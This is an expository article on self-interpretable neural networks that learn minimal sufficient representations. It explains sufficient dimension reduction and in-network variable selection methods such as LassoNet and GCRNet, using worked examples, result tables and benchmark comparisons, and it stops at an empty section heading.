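# Self-interpretable neural networks that learn a minimal sufficient representation, and what this does to predictive accuracy

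## What a minimal sufficient representation is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's output comes close to a target, such as a patient's score on a cognitive test. The function's input is a list of d measured quantities, called input variables, such as the activity levels of hundreds of genes or the pixels of an image. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on.

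A self-interpretable neural network has a structure that shows what its predictions depend on. Some of these networks learn to discard input variables, or to merge them into a few weighted sums, with the aim of keeping all the information that the inputs hold about the target. A set of quantities that keeps all of this information is a sufficient representation, and it is minimal if it has as few quantities as possible.

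Ordinary networks do nothing of the kind. Suppose that a target follows the rule

y = (x1 + x2)² + x3 + noise

and that the data hold 100 input variables, x1 to x100, so that 97 of them play no part. A standard network, meaning a fully connected one trained on all inputs with no penalty for using many, ties every input to every unit of its first layer. With 64 units there, the layer has 6,400 weights, and 6,208 of them belong to the 97 useless inputs. Training rarely brings any of these to exactly zero. The network may predict well, and still nobody could look at its weights and name the three variables that matter. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, trace several troubles to this surplus: unstable estimates, a hunger for training data, and a structure too cluttered to read.

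### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

One response is to explain the network after training, without changing it. Such post-hoc methods often fit a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's behavior near a single input. In the example, this would confuse a reader even if the network had learned the rule perfectly. Near an input where x1 + x2 = 0, the function is flat in both variables, so a local linear fit gives each a weight of about 0. Both weights are about 6 near an input where the sum is 3, and about −6 where it is −3. These weights are all correct locally, but a reader could not tell from any of them that the target depends on the sum of x1 and x2. Tan and colleagues add that an explanation made after training cannot steer the network toward a more transparent form.

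A self-interpretable network produces its prediction and explanation from the same structure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the designs by the kind of explanation they give. Neural additive models run a small separate network on each input variable and add up the results, so a reader can plot each variable's contribution as a curve. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named, such as "has a striped wing", and then predict the target from those concepts. Prototype networks compare a new case with representative cases learned in training, and other designs build in logical rules or explicit equations. The survey places LassoNet, a network that selects its own input variables, among the methods that measure how much each input contributes. Keeping only a few variables, or a few learned features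 (here always weighted sums of the inputs), requires neither a list of named concepts nor the assumption that effects simply add up. However, the explanation is less detailed, because it shows which variables or sums the prediction uses but not what the rest of the network does with them.

### Sufficient, then minimal

Write X for the whole list of inputs, Y for the target and R(X) for some reduced version of the inputs. R(X) is sufficient if

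Y ⊥ X | R(X),

where ⊥ stands for independence and the bar for "given". In words: for anyone who knows R(X), the remaining details of X carry no further information about Y. Equivalently, the whole probability distribution of Y given X is the same as its distribution given R(X).

The term "sufficient" goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The number of heads in a run of coin tosses is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias, since the order of the tosses adds no information about it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) recounts that Adragni and Cook showed in 2009 that a sufficient reduction becomes a sufficient statistic when the full data replace the inputs and the unknown parameter replaces the target. R. Dennis Cook had already drawn the connection in his *Fisher Lecture* (2007).

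Prediction often needs less than the whole distribution. When squared error measures the loss, the best possible prediction is the expected value of the target given the inputs, and it is enough that

E(Y | X) = E(Y | R(X)).

Sufficiency for the distribution implies this weaker property, but the weaker property does not imply sufficiency for the distribution. If the size of the noise in the example instead grew with x4, the expected value of y would still depend only on x1, x2 and x3, but its spread would also depend on x4. A representation without x4 would then give the best point prediction but the wrong error bars.

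Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, so the idea is useful only if we also require the smallest sufficient set. Cook and Forzani (2008) point out in *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* that the full input is "trivially sufficient", and adding more weighted sums to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. A standard network that uses all 100 inputs can therefore be sufficient without simplifying anything.

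Finding the smallest number of features requires a rule about what counts as a feature. Tang and Li (2025) observe in *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* that if any nonlinear function qualifies, E(Y | X) is a single feature that suffices for predicting the mean. With a single numerical target, the minimal number would then always be one, and that feature would be the prediction that needed explaining. Restricting features to weighted sums of the inputs makes the count informative.

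The weights of these sums form the representation matrix B. Each row of B is a learned feature and each column belongs to an input variable, so BX is the list of features, and the rest of the network computes the prediction from BX. Two numbers describe the minimal structure:

- The minimal dimension, d0, is the smallest number of features with which the best prediction is still possible. Tan and colleagues, whose network DeepIn learns features, variables and network size together, define it as the fewest nonzero rows of B among all settings of the weights that bring the network as close to the true function as it can get.
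- The relevant variables are the inputs that the best prediction needs, and s0 is their number. In a minimal B they are the nonzero columns.

Geometrically, d0 is the dimension of the central mean subspace, as long as the network is flexible enough to represent the true function. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, defined this subspace as the smallest space of weighted sums of the inputs that determines the expected value of the target. The corresponding space for the target's whole distribution, the central subspace, contains the central mean subspace and may be larger. In the version of the example where the noise depends on x4, the central subspace has three dimensions and the central mean subspace has two.

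### The example as a matrix

For y = (x1 + x2)² + x3 + noise, with noise unrelated to the inputs, two features are enough: x1 + x2, and x3. The 2-by-100 matrix B is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | … | x100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |

Columns 4 to 100 contain only zeros, so s0 = 3, and the matrix has two rows, so d0 = 2. DeepIn starts from a square matrix, here 100 by 100, so the other 98 rows would also have to become zero. One feature would not be enough, because the squared term depends on x1 + x2 and the remaining term on x3, and no single weighted sum determines both.

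Other pairs of rows would be equally correct. For example, the features x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + x2 − x3 carry the same information, since half their sum is x1 + x2 and half their difference is x3. The data can determine only the space that the rows span, as Li (1991) noted at the start of this line of work in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*. Because combining the rows in this way leaves the zero columns at zero, the data can still determine whether x4 matters, even though they can't determine what feature 1 is.

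d0 never exceeds s0, because the relevant variables could themselves serve as the features, but it can be much smaller. If a target depends on the plain average of all 100 inputs, d0 = 1 and s0 = 100. A method that only discards variables would either remove nothing or wrongly remove inputs whose individual effects are weak. Tan and colleagues criticize networks that rely on variable selection alone for this reason, since variables often act jointly and each contributes little.

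A unique minimal set of sufficient variables may not exist. If x2 were an exact copy of x1, then x1 and x3 would suffice, and so would x2 and x3, but x3, the only variable in both sets, would not suffice alone. Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, use a case of this kind to show that a smallest sufficient set can fail to exist. They prove that it does exist when the inputs have a positive probability density everywhere, which rules out exact copies. This condition still allows near copies, as neighboring pixels or genes that switch on together can be. For such inputs, the minimal set is unique in theory but hard to distinguish from other candidate sets in a finite sample.

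Weighted sums have a similar gap, because the minimal one may not be unique. For two inputs that can each be only 0 or 1, x1 + 2·x2 has a different value at each of the four possible points, and so does x1 + 3·x2. Either sum alone is therefore sufficient for any target, and neither is more minimal than the other. Cook and Li guarantee a unique central mean subspace when the inputs range over an open, convex region, a condition that binary inputs don't meet.

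### From statistics to networks

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as sufficient dimension reduction. Methods that estimate a function by averaging nearby data points break down when there are many inputs, because the number of observations they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To avoid this, Li assumed that the target depends on the inputs only through K weighted sums, combined by an unknown function. Such models are now called multi-index models. The assumption rules nothing out when K equals the number of inputs, as Li remarked, so it helps only if K is small.

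Li's method, sliced inverse regression, cuts the range of the target into slices, averages the inputs within each slice, and looks for the directions in which these averages vary most. It is fast and does not estimate the unknown function. In a simulation with 400 observations, it reduced ten inputs to two features. In the running example, however, it finds x3 but misses x1 + x2 if the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero. Flipping the signs of x1 and x2 together leaves y unchanged, so both variables average zero in every slice. A network can find x1 + x2 despite this symmetry because it fits the target directly and can learn B together with the function that follows it.

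Another weakness of the classical estimates matters more for a reader. Each of the few weighted sums they returned usually gave some weight to every input. Chen, Zou and Cook (2010), in *Coordinate-independent sparse sufficient dimension reduction and variable selection*, removed variables and reduced the dimension in one step. They penalized each variable's weights as a block, because an input is dispensable exactly when all its weights are zero (a zero column of B in the notation used here). They took the number of features as known and assumed more observations than variables. Gene data seldom meet the second assumption. The Alzheimer's data that Tan and colleagues analyze, for example, have 295 samples and, before screening, 48,157 gene expression profiles.

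### Why accuracy could go either way

Restricting a network can reduce its accuracy. If the 100 inputs are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the predictable part of y has variance 9, of which (x1 + x2)² contributes 8 and x3 contributes 1. A neural additive model can represent x1² + x2² + x3 but not the cross term 2·x1·x2, which has variance 4, so it loses four ninths of the predictable variance however much data it gets. A network confined to a single weighted sum of the inputs can capture at most eight ninths, and a network without x1 at most three ninths. Tan and colleagues likewise criticize designs with built-in constraints or interpretable intermediate layers, which often lose accuracy or flexibility in exchange for clarity.

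Reducing the inputs can also improve accuracy, because it leaves less to estimate. Dividing the range of each input into ten intervals gives 10^100 cells for 100 inputs, nearly all of them empty in any data set, but only 100 cells for two features. Networks do not average cell by cell, so this overstates the difficulty for them. But surplus weights can still fit chance patterns in the training data, which makes predictions on new cases worse. Removing the 97 useless inputs takes away that source of error without losing any information about the mean of Y, since sufficiency for the mean guarantees that E(Y | X) = E(Y | BX).

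Reducing the network to the true B therefore doesn't lower its accuracy, but the network has to learn B from data. DeepIn avoids fixing the number of features in advance by letting B be as large as d by d. B can then be the identity matrix, which passes every input through unchanged, so the network can still represent anything a standard one can. Training must find the zero rows and columns from the same limited data used to fit the rest of the network, usually with a penalty on nonzero weights. The penalty that removes columns 4 to 100 also shrinks column 3, and x3 accounts for only a ninth of the predictable variance. If the penalty is too strong, the network drops x3 and loses that ninth. If it is too weak and thirty noise columns survive, the reader gets a list of 33 variables with no indication of which three matter.

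## Selecting input variables inside the network

A network is certain to ignore an input variable only if every weight connecting that variable to the first layer is zero. In the running example, the first layer has 64 units, so x4 has 64 weights, and a single one left at 0.01 keeps x4 in the model. To select variables, training must therefore bring all the weights of each excluded variable to exactly zero.

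### Removing a variable means removing all its weights

The usual way to remove surplus weights is to add a penalty to the training loss. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Its pull on a weight fades as the weight shrinks, so weights get small but rarely reach zero. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute values. Its pull stays constant, so it sets some weights to zero, but it acts on each weight separately. If it removed each weight of a useless variable with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all 64 of the variable's weights would be zero with a probability of 0.95^64, or about 4%. Only about 4 of the 97 useless variables would leave the network, and about 96 variables would remain for a reader to interpret, even though most of the first-layer weights were zero.

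The group lasso treats all the weights that leave one input as a block. Write W_j for the block of variable j and ‖W_j‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The penalty is

λ · (‖W_1‖ + … + ‖W_d‖),

where λ sets its strength. Training alternates between an ordinary gradient step on the loss and a thresholding step, which shortens every block by a fixed amount t and deletes any block shorter than t. With t = 0.3, the block (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5 and becomes (0.16, 0.12). The block (0.15, 0.05) has length 0.16 and becomes (0, 0), so its variable is gone. *Group sparse regularization for deep neural networks* applies the same penalty to the outgoing weights of every unit, hidden units included, so that one term prunes both inputs and neurons.

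In many networks, rescaling the weights can reduce the penalty without improving the model. These networks use the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dividing the first layer's weights and offsets by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten therefore cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing any prediction. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) prevents this by adding weight decay on all layers.

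They also stress that the group lasso, like the lasso, shrinks the weight blocks of relevant and useless variables by the same amount. Because a strong penalty would shrink the relevant blocks too much, tuning tends to select a weak one, which lets noise variables in.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, tie the fate of each variable to a single number. They add a skip connection, which runs from the inputs straight to the output, so that the prediction is a linear model plus an ordinary network g:

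f(x) = θ_1·x_1 + … + θ_d·x_d + g(x).

Training minimizes

loss + λ · (|θ_1| + … + |θ_d|), subject to |W_jk| ≤ M · |θ_j|

for every variable j and every first-layer unit k. If the skip weight θ_j reaches zero, the constraint forces all first-layer weights of variable j to zero as well, and the variable leaves the whole network. The constant M sets how much nonlinear use of a variable a given skip weight permits. With M = 0 all the hidden weights vanish, and what remains is the lasso for a linear model. As M goes to infinity the constraint stops binding, and LassoNet becomes a plain network without a penalty. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 as the default.

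LassoNet can keep a variable that has no linear effect. In the running example, x1 matters only through (x1 + x2)², so its best linear weight is 0 when the inputs are symmetric around zero. But at M = 10, a hidden weight of 1 requires a skip weight of only 0.1, and g can learn to subtract the unwanted 0.1·x1 from the prediction.

For each variable, the thresholding step finds the weights that satisfy the constraint and are closest to the current ones, with a penalty of t per unit of skip weight. For example, let M = 1 and t = 0.3, and let a variable have a skip weight of 0.5 and hidden weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The lasso alone would cut the skip weight to 0.2, but the constraint would then force the hidden weight of 0.4 down to 0.2 too. The best compromise sets both to (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The hidden weight of 0.1 is already below 0.3, so it does not change.

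LassoNet keeps a variable at this step only if |θ_j| plus M times the sum of its absolute hidden weights exceeds t. For a variable with a skip weight of 0.1 and hidden weights of 0.15 and 0.05, the total at M = 1 is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.3. This equals the threshold, so the variable drops out. At the default M = 10, the total would be 2.1 and the variable would stay. With that setting, LassoNet does much more than screen for linear effects.

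The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network on all variables without a penalty.
2. Raise λ by a small factor.
3. For a fixed number of rounds, take a gradient step on all weights and then apply the thresholding step to each variable.
4. Go back to step 2 until no variable is left.

The result is a path of networks with fewer and fewer variables, and the user can pick the one with the lowest error on held-out data. For linear models, statisticians usually go from few variables to many. Lemhadri and colleagues found that this direction gets a neural network stuck in poor solutions, whereas starting from the full network preserves much of its ability to predict new cases. Luo and Halabi found a similar problem with their own penalty when they started from a sparse network, which kept the same few variables and then added all the others at once. Going from dense to sparse also takes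 little computation, because each network on the path starts from the previous one and needs little further training.

The penalty leaves the surviving weights too small, so Lemhadri and colleagues recommend retraining on the selected variables alone. In one test of the selection, they added 13 columns of noise to a housing data set with 13 real variables. The test error was lowest with 13 variables in the model, 12 of them real.

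### GCRNet: a penalty that lets go of large weights

Refitting corrects the weights but doesn't change which variables were selected. Luo and Halabi change the penalty to reduce the effect of shrinkage on the selection itself. Their method, which Tan and colleagues call GCRNet, keeps the blocks of the group lasso but uses a concave penalty, whose pull toward zero starts at full strength for short blocks, weakens as a block grows, and ends at a set length. They use two such penalties from the statistics of linear models, MCP and SCAD. Under MCP with a threshold of 0.3 and a cutoff at length 0.9, a block of length 0.25 shrinks to zero, as it would under the group lasso. A block of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, compared with 0.2 under the group lasso, and a block of length 1 keeps its full length, whereas the group lasso would shrink it to 0.7.

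In the simulations, the target depends on four variables through a mixture of a logarithm, a product, a linear term and an exponential. The false positive rate below is the share of irrelevant variables that a method selects. All figures are averages over 200 simulated data sets, each with a numerical target and 500 observations. The stochastic gates in the table randomly switch inputs on and off during training.

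| Method | False positive rate, 20 variables | False positive rate, 1,000 variables | Relevant variables missed, 1,000 variables | Variables selected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 96.0% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 245.0 |
| Stochastic gates | 7.2% | 1.6% | 12.1% | 19.2 |
| GCRNet with MCP | 2.1% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.1 |
| GCRNet with SCAD | 2.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 4.1 |

With 20 variables, the group lasso selected nearly all of them, and its false positive rate rose with more data, reaching 86.7% with 300 observations. This is probably because Luo and Halabi tuned the penalty for prediction on held-out data, and with more data a weak penalty already predicts well. With 1,000 variables, the group lasso selected 245 but missed more than a quarter of the four that mattered.

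Selection also improved accuracy. A network without selection predicted worst in every scenario, while GCRNet predicted nearly as well as a network given only the four relevant variables. Selection was harder when the target was yes-or-no. With 1,000 variables, GCRNet missed about 16% of the relevant ones in that case, though it selected only 0.3% of the irrelevant ones.

### Multipliers, gates and pathways

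Deep feature selection (DFS), a 2021 method that Tan and colleagues compare with DeepIn, puts a selection layer in front of the network. The layer scales each input by its own multiplier, and a multiplier of zero removes the input. DFS limits how many multipliers can be nonzero. Penalizing their size instead would reopen the loophole described above, because a large first-layer weight can compensate for a tiny multiplier. Such rescaling doesn't change how many multipliers are nonzero, but the user has to choose the number of variables or search over it.

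Stochastic gates replace the multiplier with a random switch. Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, set out how one common version works. Each variable has a gate that opens with probability π, training adjusts π, and the loss includes a charge for every open gate. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth stand-in:

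gate = σ( [log(π/(1 − π)) + log(U/(1 − U))] / τ ),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the function σ squeezes any number into that range. With π = 0.9 and U = 0.05, the gate is 0.18 at τ = 0.5 and below 0.001 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the "temperature" τ thus turns a dimmer into a switch. Luo and Halabi object that the gates never fully shut out the unselected variables during training and prediction, and that the user needs a cutoff to decide which weak variables count as selected.

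A plain list of variables also doesn't show which ones work together. In the running example, a perfect selector returns x1, x2 and x3 without showing that x1 and x2 act as a pair. Imrie and colleagues train several gated selectors side by side, each selecting its own group, so the ideal output would be {x1, x2} and {x3}. They have genetics in mind, where a disease may require several mutations at once.

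*Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) introduces SparXnet, which makes the rest of the network readable as well. The user chooses a number of pathways, K. Each pathway takes a weighted average of the inputs, passes it through its own one-input, one-output network, and adds the result to the prediction. The averaging weights come from a softmax, which divides a list of scores by a temperature and turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.1 the first weight is 0.99995 and the other two are almost 0. As the temperature falls, each pathway puts nearly all its weight on one variable, and SparXnet becomes a neural additive model with at most K variables.

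Like any additive model, SparXnet then cannot capture the product x1·x2. It does better on the running example if the softmax does not settle on one variable, because a pathway that gives x1 and x2 a weight of one half each can compute 4·((x1 + x2)/2)², which equals (x1 + x2)². Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the softmax may not settle, and that mixed pathways can be more accurate but less interpretable. Two pathways may also select the same variable, which leaves fewer than K distinct variables.

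The evidence for SparXnet is thin so far. It was tested on data with one relevant variable, up to five noise variables and about 1,000 observations. It found the relevant variable in every run and predicted much better than a fully connected network, but this is an easy test. It also beat a fully connected network on five of six real data sets, but XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, beat it on all six. The comparison on real data also favors SparXnet, because Ledent and Liu tuned the random split into training and test data along with SparXnet's settings.

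### Which methods carry a guarantee

Here, selection consistency means that the chance of recovering exactly the right set of variables tends to 1 as the data grow. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks (2020)* reports that nobody had proved this for the plain group lasso in networks. It examines a remedy from Dinh and Ho that fits the network twice. The first fit uses the group lasso. In the second, each variable's penalty is inversely related to the length of its block in the first. If the penalty is simply divided by that length, a variable with a block of length 1 gets the normal penalty, and one with a block of length 0.05 gets a penalty twenty times as large. The second fit therefore shrinks strong variables much less and removes weak ones. The theory covers networks built from analytic functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. Luo and Halabi point out that Dinh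 and Ho assume the true relationship is exactly a neural network.

In the published version of their paper, Luo and Halabi (2025) add finite-sample guarantees for GCRNet, covering both selection consistency and prediction accuracy. DFS also has a consistency proof, but it assumes a condition on the curvature of the loss that is hard to check for a deep network. LassoNet has no theorem of this kind. The guarantee in SparXnet's title concerns prediction. The number of observations it needs grows in proportion to K but only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. A model can satisfy this bound and still select the wrong variable, such as a close proxy for the right one.

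*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks (2025)* takes the stricter view that no earlier method came with a guarantee for general nonlinear models. It proves selection consistency for its own method, requiring only that the function be smooth. The method uses a formula by the statistician Charles Stein to recover a function's average curvature from the data without fitting the function first. In the running example with independent standard normal inputs, the average curvature is 2 for every pairing of x1 and x2 and zero elsewhere. Average curvature alone would therefore reveal x1 and x2 but not x3, whose effect is linear.

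Consistency describes what happens as the data grow without limit, so it is a weak guarantee for a hospital with only 300 patients. Consistency theorems also usually concern the weights that exactly minimize the penalized loss, but gradient descent may stop at other weights.

### Where a few strong variables is a fair assumption

All these methods work best when a few variables carry most of the signal and each stands out from chance. The second condition is hard to meet. Among 1,000 useless variables measured on 300 people, the strongest correlation with the target will typically be about 0.2 by chance, while a relevant variable that explains 1% of the target's variance has a true correlation of 0.1. A target that depends on dozens of such variables is predictable in principle, but a selector has little chance of identifying them individually.

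Panels of genes or proteins fit the assumption fairly well because a column refers to the same molecule in every sample, each measurement costs money, and biologists are often looking for a handful of markers. On a data set of 77 proteins in mice, LassoNet captured 70% of the signal with about a fifth of the proteins, but it needed about 35, more than a handful, to reach its best accuracy.

Luo and Halabi's data from a prostate cancer trial show how signal strength matters. They used earlier research to cut 498,801 genetic variants to a few hundred, leaving 635 variables, including eight known clinical markers, for 631 patients. GCRNet selected most of the significant clinical markers but only some of the important variants. The group lasso predicted survival about equally well with a longer list, so the two methods' similar accuracy is little help in deciding which list is right.

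Selecting individual pixels works poorly for most images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes the meaning of every column of the data, so "pixel 312 matters" is not a fact about the object in the picture. Lemhadri and colleagues make this point and suggest selecting learned visual patterns instead. Pixel selection does work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are centered. Luo and Halabi trained networks on 500 noisy images of 7s and 8s. The networks mostly chose pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits differ, and reached a median accuracy above 91%. To tell 5s from 6s, one of the LassoNet models that Lemhadri and colleagues display uses 220 of the 784 pixels. A reader would see these as a region at the lower left of the 6 rather than as a list of variables. Neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, so the exact pixels chosen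 within the region mean little.

### An outside benchmark

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) introduces five artificial data sets whose relevant variables are known, because nobody knows the right list for real data. Each set has 1,000 observations in two equally large classes. In RING, an observation is positive if two of its variables place it inside a ring. In XOR, an observation is positive if exactly one of two variables is above one half, so neither variable alone helps predict the class. Two further sets combine these rules, one of them with an additive effect of two more variables. The fifth, DAG, simulates a network of causes and misleading correlations. Each of the first four sets also includes enough irrelevant variables to bring its total to 2,048.

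If a set has k relevant variables, the score is the percentage of a method's top k choices that are relevant. For the first four sets, the score is an average over all sizes. The small versions contain few irrelevant variables, so even random choices score roughly 18% to 25%.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG, causes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
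| mRMR | 100.0 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 14.3 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 21.2 | 67.4 | 35.8 | 58.6 | 16.7 |

Only LassoNet and CancelOut, which puts a learned multiplier on each input, are neural networks. A random forest averages many decision trees. Relief compares each case with its nearest neighbors, and mRMR looks for variables that are informative about the class but not redundant with each other. The paper concludes that random forests and Relief outperform the neural methods on every set except XOR. Its scores support this for random forests, but Relief scores below LassoNet on both combined sets and ties with it on DAG. mRMR is a better runner-up to random forests than Relief.

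The trees fail on XOR because they grow one split at a time. Splitting on either relevant variable leaves the two classes as evenly mixed as before, so the split scores no better than one on an irrelevant variable. A network can adjust its weights for both variables together. LassoNet found both XOR variables every time with up to 512 variables in the data, but failed at 1,024 and 2,048.

The networks had trouble learning the task on RING. With more than 32 variables, every model except the random forest predicted at close to chance level, and a network that has not learned the rule cannot be used to identify which variables the rule uses. Passemiers and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because good variable selection and an accurate model each depend on the other. Predictive accuracy is therefore a useful first check, since the variables selected by a network that barely beats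 guessing can't be trusted.

The published version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024), adds 11 real data sets. Random forests again came first, with an average rank of 6.3, but LassoNet was close behind at 7.2, and mRMR fell to near the bottom at 14.4. The differences were small, and the scoring was not neutral, because each method's score came from a random forest trained on the variables it chose. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* criticizes earlier benchmarks for relying on toy synthetic data or classical models, and instead scores each selection by how well neural networks predict from it.

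Results also depend a good deal on settings. DeepPINK, a neural selector that compares each variable with an artificial copy called a knockoff, predicted at chance level on DAG in the 2023 version. In the 2024 version, with a changed set-up, it scored 70% at ranking positive cases above negative ones, where 50% is chance. LassoNet ran with its default settings in both versions. The benchmark also leaves out GCRNet, DFS, stochastic gates and SparXnet, so it cannot show whether a concave penalty would have helped the networks on RING.

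## Networks that pass the input through a narrow layer

A narrow layer can simplify a network whose target depends on the average of 100 inputs, even though discarding variables cannot. Suppose the first layer of a network for the running example has two units, followed by an ordinary layer of 64. Each of the two units computes a weighted sum of the 100 inputs, and the rest of the network receives only these two numbers. Any two cases with the same two sums therefore get the same prediction, so training has to produce sums that differ whenever the expected targets differ. For y = (x1 + x2)² + x3 + noise, the sums x1 + x2 and x3 meet this requirement. The narrow layer also reduces the number of weights between the inputs and the 64 units from 6,400 to 328.

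A narrow layer limits the number of features but not the number of inputs, since each feature is a weighted sum that usually includes all 100 variables. The layer can therefore reduce the rows of B to the minimum, but a reader cannot tell from it which variables are irrelevant.

### Weighted sums: a narrow first layer

Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, tested whether ordinary training finds the right weighted sums of the inputs. Their first test used a toy target, (x1 − 2·x2)³ plus a little noise, with ten inputs between 0 and 1. The network passed the inputs through q linear units and then a layer of 64 units, for every q from 1 to 10. At every width, the true direction (1, −2, 0, …, 0) lay almost entirely inside the space that the q sums spanned. This means little at q = 10, because ten independent sums of ten inputs span the whole input space.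 Better evidence comes from the product of the two weight matrices, whose strongest direction closely matched the true one at every width. Training had therefore put most of the weight on the one useful sum, even when the network had room for ten.

Xu and Yu's main network has d inputs, then a narrow layer without offsets or an activation function, then ordinary layers of h and h/2 units, and one output. In the simulations, h is 64 or 128. Training minimizes the squared error, with no penalty and no separate first estimate of B. Kapla, Fertl and Bura trained a similar network in 2022, but they first computed a starting value for B in a separate stage, which Xu and Yu think may be unnecessary.

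Their first theorem assumes that the narrow layer has exactly d0 units. If the rest of the network is large enough, the network with the lowest expected squared error has a first layer that spans the central mean subspace. The proof compares a wrong first layer with a right one:

1. Under a wrong layer, some cases share the same sums but have different expected targets. The later layers cannot tell these cases apart, so the expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by more than some amount t, which is positive.
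2. Under a right layer, the later layers can approximate the true function as closely as needed. If they come within √t/2 of it everywhere, the expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by less than t/4.
3. For every network with a wrong layer there is thus a better one with a right layer, so a wrong layer cannot be optimal.

In the running example with independent standard normal inputs, a first layer that computes x1 + x2 and x4 leaves all of x3's variance, which is 1, unexplained. This error is easy to detect in a finite sample. If the layer instead tilts x3 by 10 degrees toward x4, the unexplained variance is only 0.03, which is hard to detect.

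The theorem also assumes that the true function is continuous in a fairly mild sense, and that every space that differs from the true one by a given amount leaves at least a fixed share of the variance unexplained. A constant function violates the second assumption because a network can fit it equally well with any B.

Under the second theorem, the distance between the space estimated from data and the true one tends to zero in probability as the sample grows, provided that the target does not have very heavy tails and the network's depth grows only slowly with the sample. The limit on size is essential because almost any single weighted sum takes a different value at every training point, so a network of unlimited size could fit the training data perfectly from a useless sum. Liang, Sun and Liang (2022), in *Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction with a Stochastic Neural Network*, had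 criticized earlier methods on these grounds, since a flexible enough network leaves the features in its narrow layer undetermined. Xu and Yu's theorem avoids the problem by restricting the network, but like most consistency theorems it covers only the weights with the lowest possible training loss. It also assumes that d0 is known. If B is square and its rank is not limited, they can show only that the optimal first layer contains the right space, possibly along with many unnecessary directions.

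Xu and Yu then compared the network with five classical methods on simulated data. Li's sliced inverse regression (SIR) compares the inputs' averages across slices of the target, while SAVE compares their variances. PHD searches for directions of strong average curvature, MAVE fits many local linear models, and GKDR uses kernels, which measure the similarity between cases. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true spaces over 100 replicates, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column gives the approximate distance for a randomly chosen space.

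| Setting | Network | MAVE | GKDR | SIR | SAVE | PHD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x1⁴, 10 inputs, n = 100 | 0.135 | 0.160 | 0.388 | 0.897 | 0.315 | 0.623 | 1.34 |
| 1: x1⁴, 30 inputs, n = 200 | 0.276 | 0.214 | 1.012 | 0.946 | 0.298 | 0.807 | 1.39 |
| 2: log(x1 + x1·x2), noise 0.1 | 0.296 | 0.730 | 1.130 | 0.665 | 0.319 | 1.550 | 1.79 |
| 2: same, noise 0.2 | 0.628 | 0.899 | 1.155 | 0.705 | 0.338 | 1.526 | 1.79 |
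| 2: same, noise 0.5 | 1.197 | 1.187 | 1.278 | 0.830 | 0.367 | 1.567 | 1.79 |
| 3: three sums and a jump, n = 200 | 0.639 | 1.246 | 1.759 | 1.669 | 1.728 | 1.740 | 1.73 |
| 3: same, n = 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.924 | 0.554 | 1.652 | 1.678 | 1.737 | 1.73 |
| 4: four features, n = 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.293 | 0.368 | 1.363 | 0.429 | 0.960 | 2.19 |
| 4: eight features, n = 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.360 | 0.344 | 1.410 | 0.364 | 0.735 | 1.79 |

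The network clearly outperforms the other methods in settings 3 and 4, which have three to eight features. In setting 3, SIR, SAVE and PHD do no better than chance even with 1,000 observations. The function in that setting jumps from one value to another, which the theorems exclude, so the network can work beyond the conditions of the proof. It does worse in setting 2, which has 200 observations. At the lowest noise level it is slightly more accurate than SAVE, but at the highest its error is more than three times as large, while SAVE's has hardly changed. This is probably because the network fits the noisy target values directly, whereas SAVE uses them only to sort cases into slices. Every method received the true number of features, and no setting had more than 30 inputs, so these results don't show how well the network would perform with thousands of genes.

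### Nonlinear features and the whole distribution

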